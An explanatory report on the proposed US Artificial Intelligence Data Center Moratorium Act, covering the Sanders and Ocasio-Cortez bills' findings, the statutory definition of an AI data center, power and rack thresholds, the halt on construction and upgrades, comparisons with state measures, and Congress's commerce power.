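# The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act: what the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills provide

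## What is the Act, and what problem do its sponsors say it addresses?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is a proposed US federal law that would stop companies from building or upgrading the large data centers that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. The moratorium would last until Congress enacts laws on AI safety, workers, consumers and the environment, and expressly ends it. The Act would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House bill, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026. Neither chamber has passed the legislation, so it has no legal effect.

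### Data centers, server racks and megawatts

A data center is a facility full of computers, called servers, that store, process and transmit data. Some companies run their own, and others rent space in another firm's center. Demand for computing, especially for AI, has led to "hyperscale" centers, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report from Congress's research service. These centers hold at least 5,000 servers and take up at least 10,000 square feet. Some cover a million square feet or more.

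Servers stand in racks, metal cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects that by 2027 a single rack in an advanced data center could have the peak power demand of 65 households. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. The electricity turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Lawson and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of a data center's power runs the computing equipment and that cooling typically accounts for another 40%.

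The power of a whole site is usually given in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and both units measure the rate at which equipment draws electricity. The IEA puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 MW. A hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 MW, which over a year equals the electricity use of 100,000 households, or very roughly 1,000 households per megawatt. The largest site under construction at the time of the IEA's estimate could use as much as 2 million households. Both units matter for the Act because its definition of an AI data center depends partly on a site's total power and partly on the power that reaches one rack.

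AI developers need sites this large both to train models and to run them. Training a model requires an enormous calculation over a body of data. Thousands of specialized chips share the work and constantly exchange results, which works best when they are close together. Once the model is in service, every user request takes more computation. The IEA found that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% worldwide in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers.

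Data centers used about 4.7% of U.S. electricity in 2024, according to a Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues cite. The study projected that this share would rise to between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly people will adopt AI or how efficient the hardware will become. A study for an environmental advocacy group concluded that such projections tend to be too high.

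### From a video to two bills

Environmental campaigners proposed a national halt before members of Congress did. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch first called for one in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) that people mostly dismissed the call out of hand. In December, more than 200 organizations signed a letter to congressional leaders making the same demand, citing electricity bills and the climate.

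Sanders took up the demand on 16 December 2025, in a social media post that Futurism reproduced. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, reported that this probably made him the first member of Congress to back a national halt. His reasons differed from those given earlier, as he talked about jobs and children's development and did not mention the climate. Common Dreams reported that in the video he quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots would "replace all jobs" and Bill Gates's that humans "won't be needed for most things". Both quotations appeared in the text of the bill three months later.

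Sanders filed his bill on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez filed the House bill three months later, on 24 June. Many accounts give the March date for both. Daly's Associated Press report, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) both say that the two lawmakers introduced a bill that day. The joint press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), more carefully uses the verb "announced". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same day that Ocasio-Cortez planned a House bill "in coming weeks", and Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* also described the House bill as still to come. Office of Rep. André Carson's *Carson Introduces Data Center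 Moratorium Bill* (2026), a press release from a House cosponsor, says the bill was introduced "today" but is dated 29 June, five days after the introduction.

The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Sanders was the only sponsor. The House bill started with more company. The official record, U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), names nine cosponsors at introduction, all Democrats:

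- James McGovern of Massachusetts
- Rashida Tlaib of Michigan
- Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey
- Adelita Grijalva of Arizona
- Terri Sewell of Alabama
- Jesús García of Illinois
- Daniel Goldman of New York
- Steve Cohen of Tennessee
- André Carson of Indiana

The House referred H.R. 9442 to its Committee on Energy and Commerce and its Committee on Foreign Affairs, each to consider the parts within its jurisdiction. Foreign Affairs presumably received the bill because of the export ban, since that committee handles export controls.

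Neither bill had advanced by the end of August 2026. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that several House members were still urging passage in mid-November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce the Act.

### Two bills, one text

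*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) calls the Sanders bill the "Senate companion". Members introduce companion bills, which are identical or nearly identical, in both chambers so that committees in each can work on the proposal at the same time. The label has no legal force. To become law, a single text must pass both the House and the Senate and then get the president's signature or survive a veto.

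The operative sections, which would create duties and prohibitions, have the same wording in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and in the U.S. House of Representatives text that Ocasio-Cortez released. LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, marks the House bill as "Same As" the Senate bill, S. 4214, on its page *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). An analysis of one bill therefore applies to the other.

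The House bill also repeats outdated figures from the Senate bill. The Senate bill, introduced in March, put Musk's wealth at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction of this Act". The House bill uses the same figure and phrase, though it was introduced three months later. It also repeats the Senate bill's figures for the wealth of Jeff Bezos ($233 billion), Mark Zuckerberg ($214 billion), Larry Ellison ($203 billion) and Gates ($101 billion). These numbers have no legal effect, but the repetition suggests that nobody revised the findings between the two filings.

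The Act has four sections:

- **Section 1** contains the short title.
- **Section 2** contains findings, which are statements about why the law is necessary.
- **Section 3** is the core. It defines an AI data center, imposes the moratorium on building and upgrading such centers, and lists what later laws must ensure before the moratorium can end (the lifting conditions). One of those laws must also terminate the moratorium in so many words (express termination). The same section requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center.
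- **Section 4** is the export ban, which the Secretary of Commerce would carry out.

The sponsors also issued a summary, *Section by Section* (2026), which has no legal force. It repeats the bill's findings but words much of the rest differently.

### What the findings are about

Section 2 is the closest thing in the Act to an official statement of the problem. It consists almost entirely of statements by technology executives and AI researchers. The section lists ten items as warnings about "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI and cites six more to show that experts and company heads have called for regulation or a pause.

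Jobs dominate the warnings. Six of the ten concern the replacement of human labor:

- Musk on the end of all jobs
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years
- Bezos's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots
- Gates on humans becoming unnecessary for most things
- Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI on the automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months
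- Jim Farley of Ford on the loss of half of US white-collar jobs within a decade

The Act next cites warnings of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, puts the chance that it will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. Musk speaks of "summoning the demon", and Amodei doubts whether society is mature enough to handle the power it is about to receive. The Act also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the size and speed of the coming change, and Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, predicting constant surveillance.

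Only the tenth item mentions electricity. It concerns a data center that Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which is "the size of Manhattan" and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. No item mentions water, household bills, noise, air pollution or public subsidies. So little attention to these subjects is strange in a bill about buildings, especially because section 3 covers them all, either in the conditions for lifting the moratorium or in the reporting duties.

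The list is uneven as evidence. Several of the ten items are plans or predictions rather than warnings. Zuckerberg's is a construction project, Bezos's is a business plan, and Ellison's is a prediction that citizens will be "on their best behavior", which is not obviously a complaint. Most of the people quoted run companies that sell or use AI, so they have a commercial reason to describe it as powerful. The sponsors evidently mean the quotations as admissions, and they have some force as admissions, because if the people building AI expect mass unemployment, it is hard to accuse Congress of inventing the worry. But predictions such as Suleyman's are not measurements, and section 2 cites no studies or employment statistics.

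The calls for regulation or a pause do not fully match the Act, and none of the six items calls for a halt to construction. Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei attached a similar condition about other countries. The Act's moratorium has no such condition and would bind only sites in the United States, although the export ban is meant to put pressure on the rest of the world. In his passage, Sam Altman of OpenAI asks for coordination and a global regulatory framework, but not a pause. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and a later statement from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others do call for a halt, but to the training of the most powerful systems and the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

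Sanders has explained elsewhere that the halt on building is supposed to slow AI itself, and so give Congress time to debate the rules. The March press release repeats a phrase from the December video about giving "democracy a chance to catch up". It is uncertain how much time the halt would provide. Existing data centers could keep running, and the IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold each year, so the same buildings can do more work each year. But the IEA also notes that newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, which would strain their capacity.

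Outside the bill, the sponsors describe a broader problem. In her statement, Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal legislation for government surveillance with AI, sexually explicit deepfakes and higher electric bills. At the March press conference, Noor reported, she attributed more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year to AI. Sanders spoke of lonely teenagers who befriend chatbots, convincing fake images of politicians, and machines that escape human control. Carson framed the bill mainly around family budgets and jobs. The emphasis also changed over time. Sanders's March release describes a safeguard against AI products that threaten "the future of humanity", a phrase in both bills. The June release from Ocasio-Cortez's office replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability".

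### What findings do in law

The findings in section 2 would not bind anyone if the Act passed. But judges sometimes use findings as evidence of a law's purpose when an operative phrase is unclear, and section 3 has several unclear phrases. For example, a court deciding when a site runs AI models "at scale" could infer from section 2 that Congress was worried about systems able to displace workers in large numbers or escape control, and might then exclude a small firm's customer-service chatbot. Section 2 would give a court almost no help in deciding what counts as harm to the environment. The findings cannot change operative text that is clear, such as a numerical threshold.

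Congressional findings can also matter when someone disputes Congress's power to pass a law. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools and noted that Congress had made no findings about the effect on interstate commerce. Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison*, it held that even extensive findings are not enough on their own to make a law constitutional. Section 2 of the Act does not mention interstate commerce. This is probably a small weakness, since a multibillion-dollar construction industry's link to commerce is much easier to show than that of guns near schools.

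## Which facilities count as an AI data center?

The moratorium would apply only to facilities that meet the definition of "artificial intelligence data center" in section 3(a) of the Act. This definition differs from the everyday meaning of the term, so it can include a cryptocurrency mine that has never run an AI model and may exclude a very large cloud computing site.

### The definition as a logical test

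The U.S. Senate text covers "all the buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items, such as server racks" that pass a series of tests. In short form:

> one site or connected sites AND common ownership or operation AND (AI use at scale OR (more than 20 MW AND (racks that can receive 20 kW OR liquid cooling)))

To count as an AI data center, a facility must be in one place, be under common ownership or operation, and meet either an AI-use test or a hardware test. The AI-use test, in paragraph (3)(A), covers sites that "are used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The hardware test, in paragraph (3)(B), applies whether or not anyone runs AI at the site. It covers sites above 20 MW that can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid.

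The 20 MW figure appears only in the hardware test, so it is not a general minimum. A 5 MW site that runs AI models at scale is an AI data center under the AI-use test. That test matters mainly for small sites, because almost any site above 20 MW with modern AI equipment would already pass the hardware test. If the AI-use test did not cover sites below 20 MW, it would add very little, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a law some effect.

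Accounts of the bill tend to be imprecise about which facilities it covers. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, keeps the "or" between the two tests, but it replaces the 20 kW figure with "high-performance server racks" and leaves out common ownership. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted another passage of that summary as the legislative text. AP's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described a pause on "new data centers" without giving a threshold. The June release from Ocasio-Cortez's office and the bill's official title use the same phrase. Readers could wrongly conclude from these accounts that the Act covers every data center or, if they notice only the 20 MW figure, that it exempts everything smaller.

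### Which buildings belong together

The location and ownership tests determine which buildings count together, so a company could not avoid the hardware test by dividing a 60 MW campus into three 20 MW buildings or by giving each building to a different subsidiary.

Either ownership or operation is enough, which matters because AI companies often rent. Meta owns only 20% of Hyperion, its huge campus in Louisiana, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest, and Meta leases the campus. As long as Meta operates all of it, the campus is one facility under the Act, regardless of who owns it.

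The definition also applies to colocation buildings, where a landlord rents space and power to many customers. All the customers' power would count toward the landlord's 20 MW threshold, and one customer's dense racks could make the whole building qualify as an AI data center. This would affect a lot of ordinary business computing. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that third-party facilities and services now handle a larger share of organizations' computing work than the organizations' own data centers do.

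The phrase "otherwise connected sites" is harder to apply. Fiber-optic cables link almost all data centers, so a literal reading could treat buildings in different states as one facility. A court would more likely read the phrase alongside "contiguous" and "adjacent" and require some physical closeness. The Act gives no distance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center as a rule of thumb, whether or not a network joins them. Its definition also requires specialized AI hardware, which the Act's does not.

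### Rack power and liquid cooling

A rack that draws 20 kW gives off about as much heat as 13 portable electric heaters. AI chips are the main reason some racks now draw far more. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives average ratings of 150 to 350 watts for one manufacturer's general-purpose data center processors. An advanced graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, can have a maximum rating of 700 watts. The report also cites an experiment in which a computer with eight advanced GPUs drew about 7.9 kW while training a model, so three of those computers in one rack would draw more than 20 kW.

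Most data centers cool their racks with air. Fans push chilled air through the servers, and other equipment removes the heat from the room. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, explains that this stops working at high density because a rack of around 120 kW would need air below freezing or moving at nearly gale speed.

Direct-to-chip cooling runs liquid through a metal plate on top of each chip, where the liquid absorbs heat that would otherwise warm the room. The liquid then passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a separate loop that carries it away, and returns to the chips. In immersion cooling, operators lower the electronics into a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity.

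The Act covers both methods, but not every use of water for cooling. The bill requires the liquid to reach "individual hardware components". Many air-cooled data centers pipe chilled water only to the machines that cool the room's air, which doesn't meet this requirement. A rear-door heat exchanger, a water-filled radiator on the back of a rack, is a borderline case because the liquid reaches the rack but arguably not any component in it.

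### What the thresholds would catch

A 20 kW rack draws a lot of power for a data center in general, but little for AI. Donnellan and colleagues asked owners and operators around the world about the most common rack density at their sites. The average answer was just over 11 kW in 2026, up from 9 kW a year earlier. Without a few very dense sites, the average would have been 7.8 kW. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW.

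The racks that AI companies now buy are in another class:

| Rack | Power |
|---|---|
| Most common level in the 2026 survey | 4–5 kW |
| The Act's threshold | 20 kW |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 136 kW |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW |
| NVIDIA's planned "Kyber" rack | 600 kW |

The GB300 figure is the sum of the liquid-cooled and air-cooled power that Lenovo lists for its version. The Vera Rubin figure is the cooling requirement in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA describes that system as entering full production. Data Center Dynamics reported NVIDIA's plan to launch a 600 kW rack in the second half of 2027. All three would exceed 20 kW many times over, and all three use liquid cooling, so each would qualify under either half of the test.

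The 20 kW test would also catch many sites that have little to do with AI. It depends on what a facility can deliver to "a single server rack", so one dense rack is enough. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which draws on the same survey, only 11% of operators said their most common rack density was 20 kW or more, but 39% had at least one rack at that level, up from 32% in 2025.

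Operators often install those racks for reasons other than AI. When asked what drove their densest installations, 59% of operators named business software such as databases, 21% named training generative AI, and 21% named using it. Donnellan and colleagues report that AI training and scientific computing are the leading reasons only above 50 kW. A 50 kW threshold would therefore have separated AI sites from other sites much better than 20 kW does. The 20 kW threshold is also fixed, while Donnellan and colleagues expect ordinary racks to keep getting denser as companies replace old servers.

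The 20 MW threshold would exclude few of the large projects now under way. Utility Dive reported that Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff put the average new data center at 25 MW in 2020 and nearly 80 MW for those due to open in 2025. Axios gives an average of 62 MW for large projects in the pipeline in August 2026, compared with about 34 MW for a typical Virginia site at the end of 2024. The biggest sites are far larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 MW, more than 50 times the threshold.

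Existing sites are generally smaller. In the Uptime Institute survey, 24% of operators had at least 30 MW of computing capacity, twice the share in 2023. Only about a quarter of the respondents were in the United States or Canada, so the survey is a rough guide to how many US facilities the Act would cover.

A threshold of 20 MW is fairly conventional for defining large users of electricity. The utility Pacific Power proposed a separate customer class in Oregon for new data centers of 20 MW or more, according to the energy research institute EPRI. New York has thresholds of 20 MW and 50 MW, and a different Senate bill, S. 4213, uses 25 MW.

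How to measure the 20 MW is less clear, because the Act refers to "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load". Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that "power capacity" can mean the computing load that a building can support or the grid connection that its owner has requested. The grid connection is larger because it also covers cooling and a safety margin. For example, a site with 15 MW of computers is below the threshold if only the computing load counts. It would be above the threshold, at about 21 MW in total, if cooling and other equipment also counted and added 40%, which is Epoch AI's default assumption for operators other than the largest cloud companies.

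The word "total" suggests that cooling counts. Because either rated capacity or peak load is enough, a site could qualify on its rating even if it never drew close to 20 MW. Actual draw can be well below the rating; Smith and colleagues put the average use of grid connections at around 50%.

### Worked examples

| Facility | AI-use test | Hardware test | AI data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW AI campus | Passes | Passes | Yes |
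| 5 MW university cluster | Unclear | Probably fails | Unclear |
| 60 MW air-cooled cloud site, low-power racks | Depends on the work | Fails | Depends on the work |
| 30 MW immersion-cooled cryptocurrency mine | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Liquid-cooled government supercomputer above 20 MW | Depends on the work | Passes | Yes |
| Two adjoining 12 MW buildings with dense racks, one owner | Depends on the work | Passes | Yes |
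| The same buildings, unrelated owners and operators | Depends on the work | Fails | Depends on the work |

The Act would clearly cover the AI campus, which qualifies under either of the two tests. The university cluster is a much harder case. Its 5 MW is enough for 1,152 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs, by Supermicro's specification. That is a lot of computing for a university but little for a leading AI company. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training one large model took 25.3 MW, about five times as much. A court that relied on the findings in section 2 might decide that a research cluster, like a small firm's chatbot, does not operate "at scale". The university's status would not exempt it, because the Act has no exemption for research or nonprofit organizations.

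The definition also covers "all the buildings" on a site with a common owner, and some large universities use more than 20 MW across the whole campus. Read literally, the hardware test could combine the power used by dormitories and laboratories with that of a university's computing cluster, so a cluster with dense racks could meet the test. The better reading is that the facility includes only the buildings and equipment that serve the computers, but the Act does not state that limit.

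A literal reading could even cover a car factory above 20 MW with water-cooled welding equipment, because such a factory arguably has "cooling systems that circulate liquid to individual hardware components". No court is likely to call it an AI data center. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to reject a very broad reading of the term's statutory definition. The same approach would exclude the factory, and probably the dormitories.

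At 60 MW, the cloud site is three times the size threshold, but size alone is not enough. The site fails the hardware test if it has no liquid cooling and none of its racks can receive 20 kW. The word "designed" could make this hard to judge, because a hall whose racks draw 8 kW today may be wired for 20 kW. The owner would also need to know what customers do there, because the site qualifies through the AI-use test if they run AI models at scale. Air-cooled, low-power racks do not prove that a site runs no AI, since Smith and colleagues count some servers without GPUs as AI servers.

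A cryptocurrency mine above 20 MW qualifies if its operators submerge the machines in liquid. An air-cooled mine with less than 20 kW per rack would not, even if it did the same work and used as much electricity. The sponsors may not have intended this result, which follows from using hardware to identify AI facilities.

The supercomputer qualifies for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service explains that scientific computing relied on direct liquid cooling because its equipment produced too much heat for air cooling. A machine that models the climate or nuclear weapons can therefore meet the hardware test without running any AI. Section 3 does not exempt government or national security facilities. Government lawyers could argue that Congress does not normally restrict federal agencies without mentioning them, but the definition refers to an "entity", which would ordinarily include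 an agency.

If the two 12 MW buildings have one owner, the Act treats them as a single 24 MW facility, so it is enough for one of them to have dense racks. If their owners are unrelated, each building is a separate 12 MW facility and does not meet the hardware test, unless one company operates both. Two developers who wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore have to be independent in practice as well as legally, and even then they could not run AI at scale.

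### Undefined terms and unbuilt sites

The hardware test specifies numbers, but the AI-use test depends on two terms the Act does not define, "artificial intelligence" and "at scale".

Federal law already defines artificial intelligence, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters and the software that recommends films. The drafters did not adopt it or write a narrower one, although section 4, the export ban, takes the meaning of "export" from a 2018 law. A court would therefore have to decide whether section 3 covers all such software or mainly the large, general-purpose models that the findings are about.

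"At scale" could refer to the number of chips, the amount of computing, the size of the models or the number of people who use them. These measures can conflict. A small model that screens payments for a national bank may serve tens of millions of customers from a few racks, while a laboratory may use thousands of GPUs to train a model that nobody outside it uses. If a firm runs a popular chatbot from 50 sites of 1 MW each, it is also unclear whether each site operates "at scale" or only the network does.

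The Act does not assign any agency to settle these questions. The Department of Energy would need at least a working list of sites for its quarterly reports, but section 3 does not direct the Secretary to write rules defining the terms. Courts would not have to accept the department's interpretation, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Companies with sites below 20 MW might therefore have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether the Act applies to them, and different courts could give different answers.

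The AI-use test is also hard to apply to new construction. It covers facilities that "are used" for AI, but the moratorium is largely about facilities that have not been built yet. The hardware test fits construction projects better because it includes sites "designed" for dense racks or liquid cooling. A developer planning a 15 MW AI site could argue that, because Congress wrote "designed" in one test and left it out of the other, the AI-use test must apply only to sites already in operation.

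This argument would probably fail when the developer's plans are plain. If the AI-use test applied only to operating sites, companies could build new AI data centers of up to 20 MW, and the halt on new construction would depend entirely on the hardware test. A court could avoid that by reading "are used" to include intended use. Intentions are harder to prove when a developer builds first and looks for tenants later. A 15 MW building could end up holding a hospital's records or a cluster for training AI, and the developer may not know which when construction begins. Adding words such as "or intended for use" to the AI-use test would partly fix this, but someone would still have to decide whose intention counts.

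## What would have to stop, and could owners challenge it?

Section 3(b) of the Act would halt "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" from the day the Act becomes law. Such work "may not commence or proceed" until Congress meets the lifting conditions and expressly ends the moratorium. The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way, so a contractor with a half-finished building would have to stop.

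Under the U.S. Senate text, an AI data center that was already operating could keep running and training models, even if it were far larger than the projects the Act had stopped. A company building a campus in stages could run the finished halls but would have to leave the unfinished ones empty.

The Act has no grace period or end date, so the halt would be permanent if Congress never passed the later laws. It doesn't protect developers who already hold permits, makes no exception for repairs, hospitals or defense, and doesn't authorize the president or any agency to grant waivers. A hospital's own server room would rarely meet the definition of an AI data center, but the hospital may rely on a large commercial site that does.

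The Act does not define "construction". Its definition of an AI data center includes equipment and server racks as well as buildings, so installing racks in a finished shell probably counts. Preparatory steps are harder to classify. Under the Clean Air Act, a company can "commence" construction of a major source of pollution by signing a binding contract, before physical work begins. If a court borrowed that meaning, developers could not sign such contracts. They might still be able to clear land and order transformers if the court used the everyday meaning instead.

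Read literally, the Act would even stop a crew from putting a roof on a half-built hall to keep the rain out. Local stop-work orders usually allow work needed to make a site safe. The Act has no such exception, though a judge would probably read one into it.

### A quotation that is not in the bill

A widely quoted description of the moratorium comes from the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*. It begins "A moratorium is hereby imposed" and applies the halt to "all new AI data center projects", but neither phrase appears in the bill.

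The bill is broader than the summary. It covers "new or existing" AI data centers, so the owner of a site that opened in 2019 could not expand it. The summary mentions upgrades only to new projects, which makes little sense because companies mostly upgrade existing sites. The word "proceed" in the bill also covers half-built projects, which someone relying on the summary could argue are no longer "new".

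Some of the confusion comes from the bill's official title and the heading of section 3, which both refer to the construction of "new" data centers. Courts sometimes use titles and headings to interpret an ambiguous phrase, but not to override words as clear as "or existing".

### What counts as upgrading

"Upgrading" has no definition either, and for companies that already run AI data centers it is the most important word in the section.

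Replacing a failed server with the same model is a repair in ordinary English. It restores the site to what it was, and a court would probably allow it even without a repair exception. But manufacturers stop selling old models. If the only available replacement is two generations newer, installing it makes the site more powerful, and the operator would have to guess whether that was legal.

Swapping working chips for newer ones is much more clearly an upgrade. The text lists upgrading separately from construction, so an operator would have a weak argument that the heading shows Congress was concerned only with building work. That reading also fits badly with the sponsors' wish to slow AI down, because a company could gain a lot of computing power without any construction by replacing NVIDIA GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks.

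The Act clearly forbids adding a building to an existing site, because it bans both construction and upgrades, and a new building would count as both.

Replacing an old cooling system with one that uses less water and electricity is an upgrade, so the moratorium would block it, even though the moratorium's environmental conditions are supposed to encourage such improvements. New software is probably allowed, because the definition covers only physical items.

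Other sites would become AI data centers only because of the upgrade. For example, a 30 MW building with air cooling, no rack above 8 kW and no AI work falls outside the definition, but installing one 20 kW rack would bring it within the definition. The government could call this the construction of a new AI data center. The owner could reply that the building is ten years old and was not an AI data center when the work began. The Act does not settle this question. It could arise often, since most operators in the Uptime Institute survey did not report having a rack that dense.

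The ban on upgrading would have little effect on existing data centers at first. As their equipment aged and replacement parts ran out, owners would find it harder to maintain even their current output.

### Projects that would freeze

Zuckerberg "is building" a data center in Louisiana, according to the findings in Section 2 of the Act. The Act would stop construction of any part still unfinished on the day of enactment.

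Three projects that ran into county moratoria in 2026 are each planned at more than 16 times the Act's 20 MW threshold. RCM Hill wants to build a 1,235 MW site in Hill County, Texas. Eco TIP West plans about 750 MW in Chatham County, North Carolina, including cryptocurrency mining, and Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing plans 330 MW in Imperial County, California. Together they total about 2,315 MW, roughly the electricity use of 2.3 million households.

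The local stakes can be high. The *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026), filed in court by the California developer Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, cites an economic analysis published by the county that projected more than 1,688 construction jobs and $481 million in net county tax revenue over 30 years. The project might not perform as planned, and the developer has an interest in citing favorable forecasts in its lawsuit.

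Estimates of how much data center construction local opposition has already stopped or delayed vary widely. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods, gives $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* gives $156 billion for 2025 alone. Neither figure shows what a national halt would cost, because both leave out projects that met no effective opposition, which the Act would also stop.

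A frozen project can also lose its place in line for electricity, which may delay it for longer than the freeze. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, was holding its first statewide planning round for large power users, and RCM Hill needed to enter it. To stay eligible, the company had to attest by July that it held every discretionary approval it needed, or needed none. It also had to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $61.75 million. RCM Hill argued in its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026) that a one-year county moratorium made the attestation impossible and that missing the round would delay it by at least another year.

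Under a federal moratorium, utilities and grid operators would have to decide whether stalled projects needing thousands of megawatts should keep their places in line for power. The Act gives no guidance on this. A short halt might not delay some projects much, though nobody could know in advance whether the halt would be short. Duke Energy, for example, does not expect to have power for the Chatham County site until between 2028 and 2030.

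### New York and other states

New York has come closest to what the Act proposes. In June 2026, its legislature passed a one-year moratorium bill with a 20 MW threshold. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year permit pause with a 50 MW threshold. McGuireWoods calls New York the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers.

The New York bill and the Act both use a 20 MW threshold, but the Act also covers smaller sites that run AI models at scale, which neither New York measure would. The governor's higher threshold would also exclude a 30 MW cryptocurrency mine with liquid cooling, which the Act would cover.

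A pause on permits is also milder than a halt on construction, because developers who already have all their permits can normally carry on. The Act would stop developers whether or not they have their permits.

The biggest difference from New York's pause is that the Act's moratorium would continue if politicians failed to agree. Construction would resume only if Congress passed several major laws, so those who wanted to build would need to win that legislation. New York's pause ends after a year unless the state extends it, so developers have a date to plan around, and opponents of data centers have to win another decision.

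Other states have restricted data centers in different ways. Texas halted new grid connections for them while ERCOT carries out an audit, according to McGuireWoods. Developers there can still build but can't draw power from the grid. Pennsylvania made state permits conditional on local government consent. By August 2026, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban.

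Some states protect data center development. Under a West Virginia law, for example, local governments may not restrict new data centers "in any way". That law would not exempt a developer from the Act, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

### Can Congress stop construction?

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. The obvious one here is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which comes from the Commerce Clause. In *Lopez*, the Supreme Court explained that this power covers the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways; its instrumentalities, such as trucks; and activities that substantially affect it.

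No court has directly ruled on how data centers fit within Congress's power over interstate commerce, according to the news service Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report of 3 September 2026. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce. Because data centers are essential to that network, the researchers concluded that Congress could directly regulate their design, siting, construction and operation.

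An even simpler argument may be that data centers affect interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on wheat that a farmer grew largely for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same could affect the national market. A data center campus that serves customers across the country is a much easier case for federal regulation.

Opponents could answer that states and towns should decide what people may build on their land. Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that individual data centers typically fall under state and local siting jurisdiction. Davidson (2026) reported that analysts consider it untested whether federal authority over data centers is unlimited.

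But tradition is not a constitutional barrier. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld detailed federal rules on how coal companies could mine private land and restore it afterwards. At least the moratorium itself also avoids the rule against Congress giving orders to states, because it binds builders and not state officials. A challenge to Congress's basic power would probably fail.

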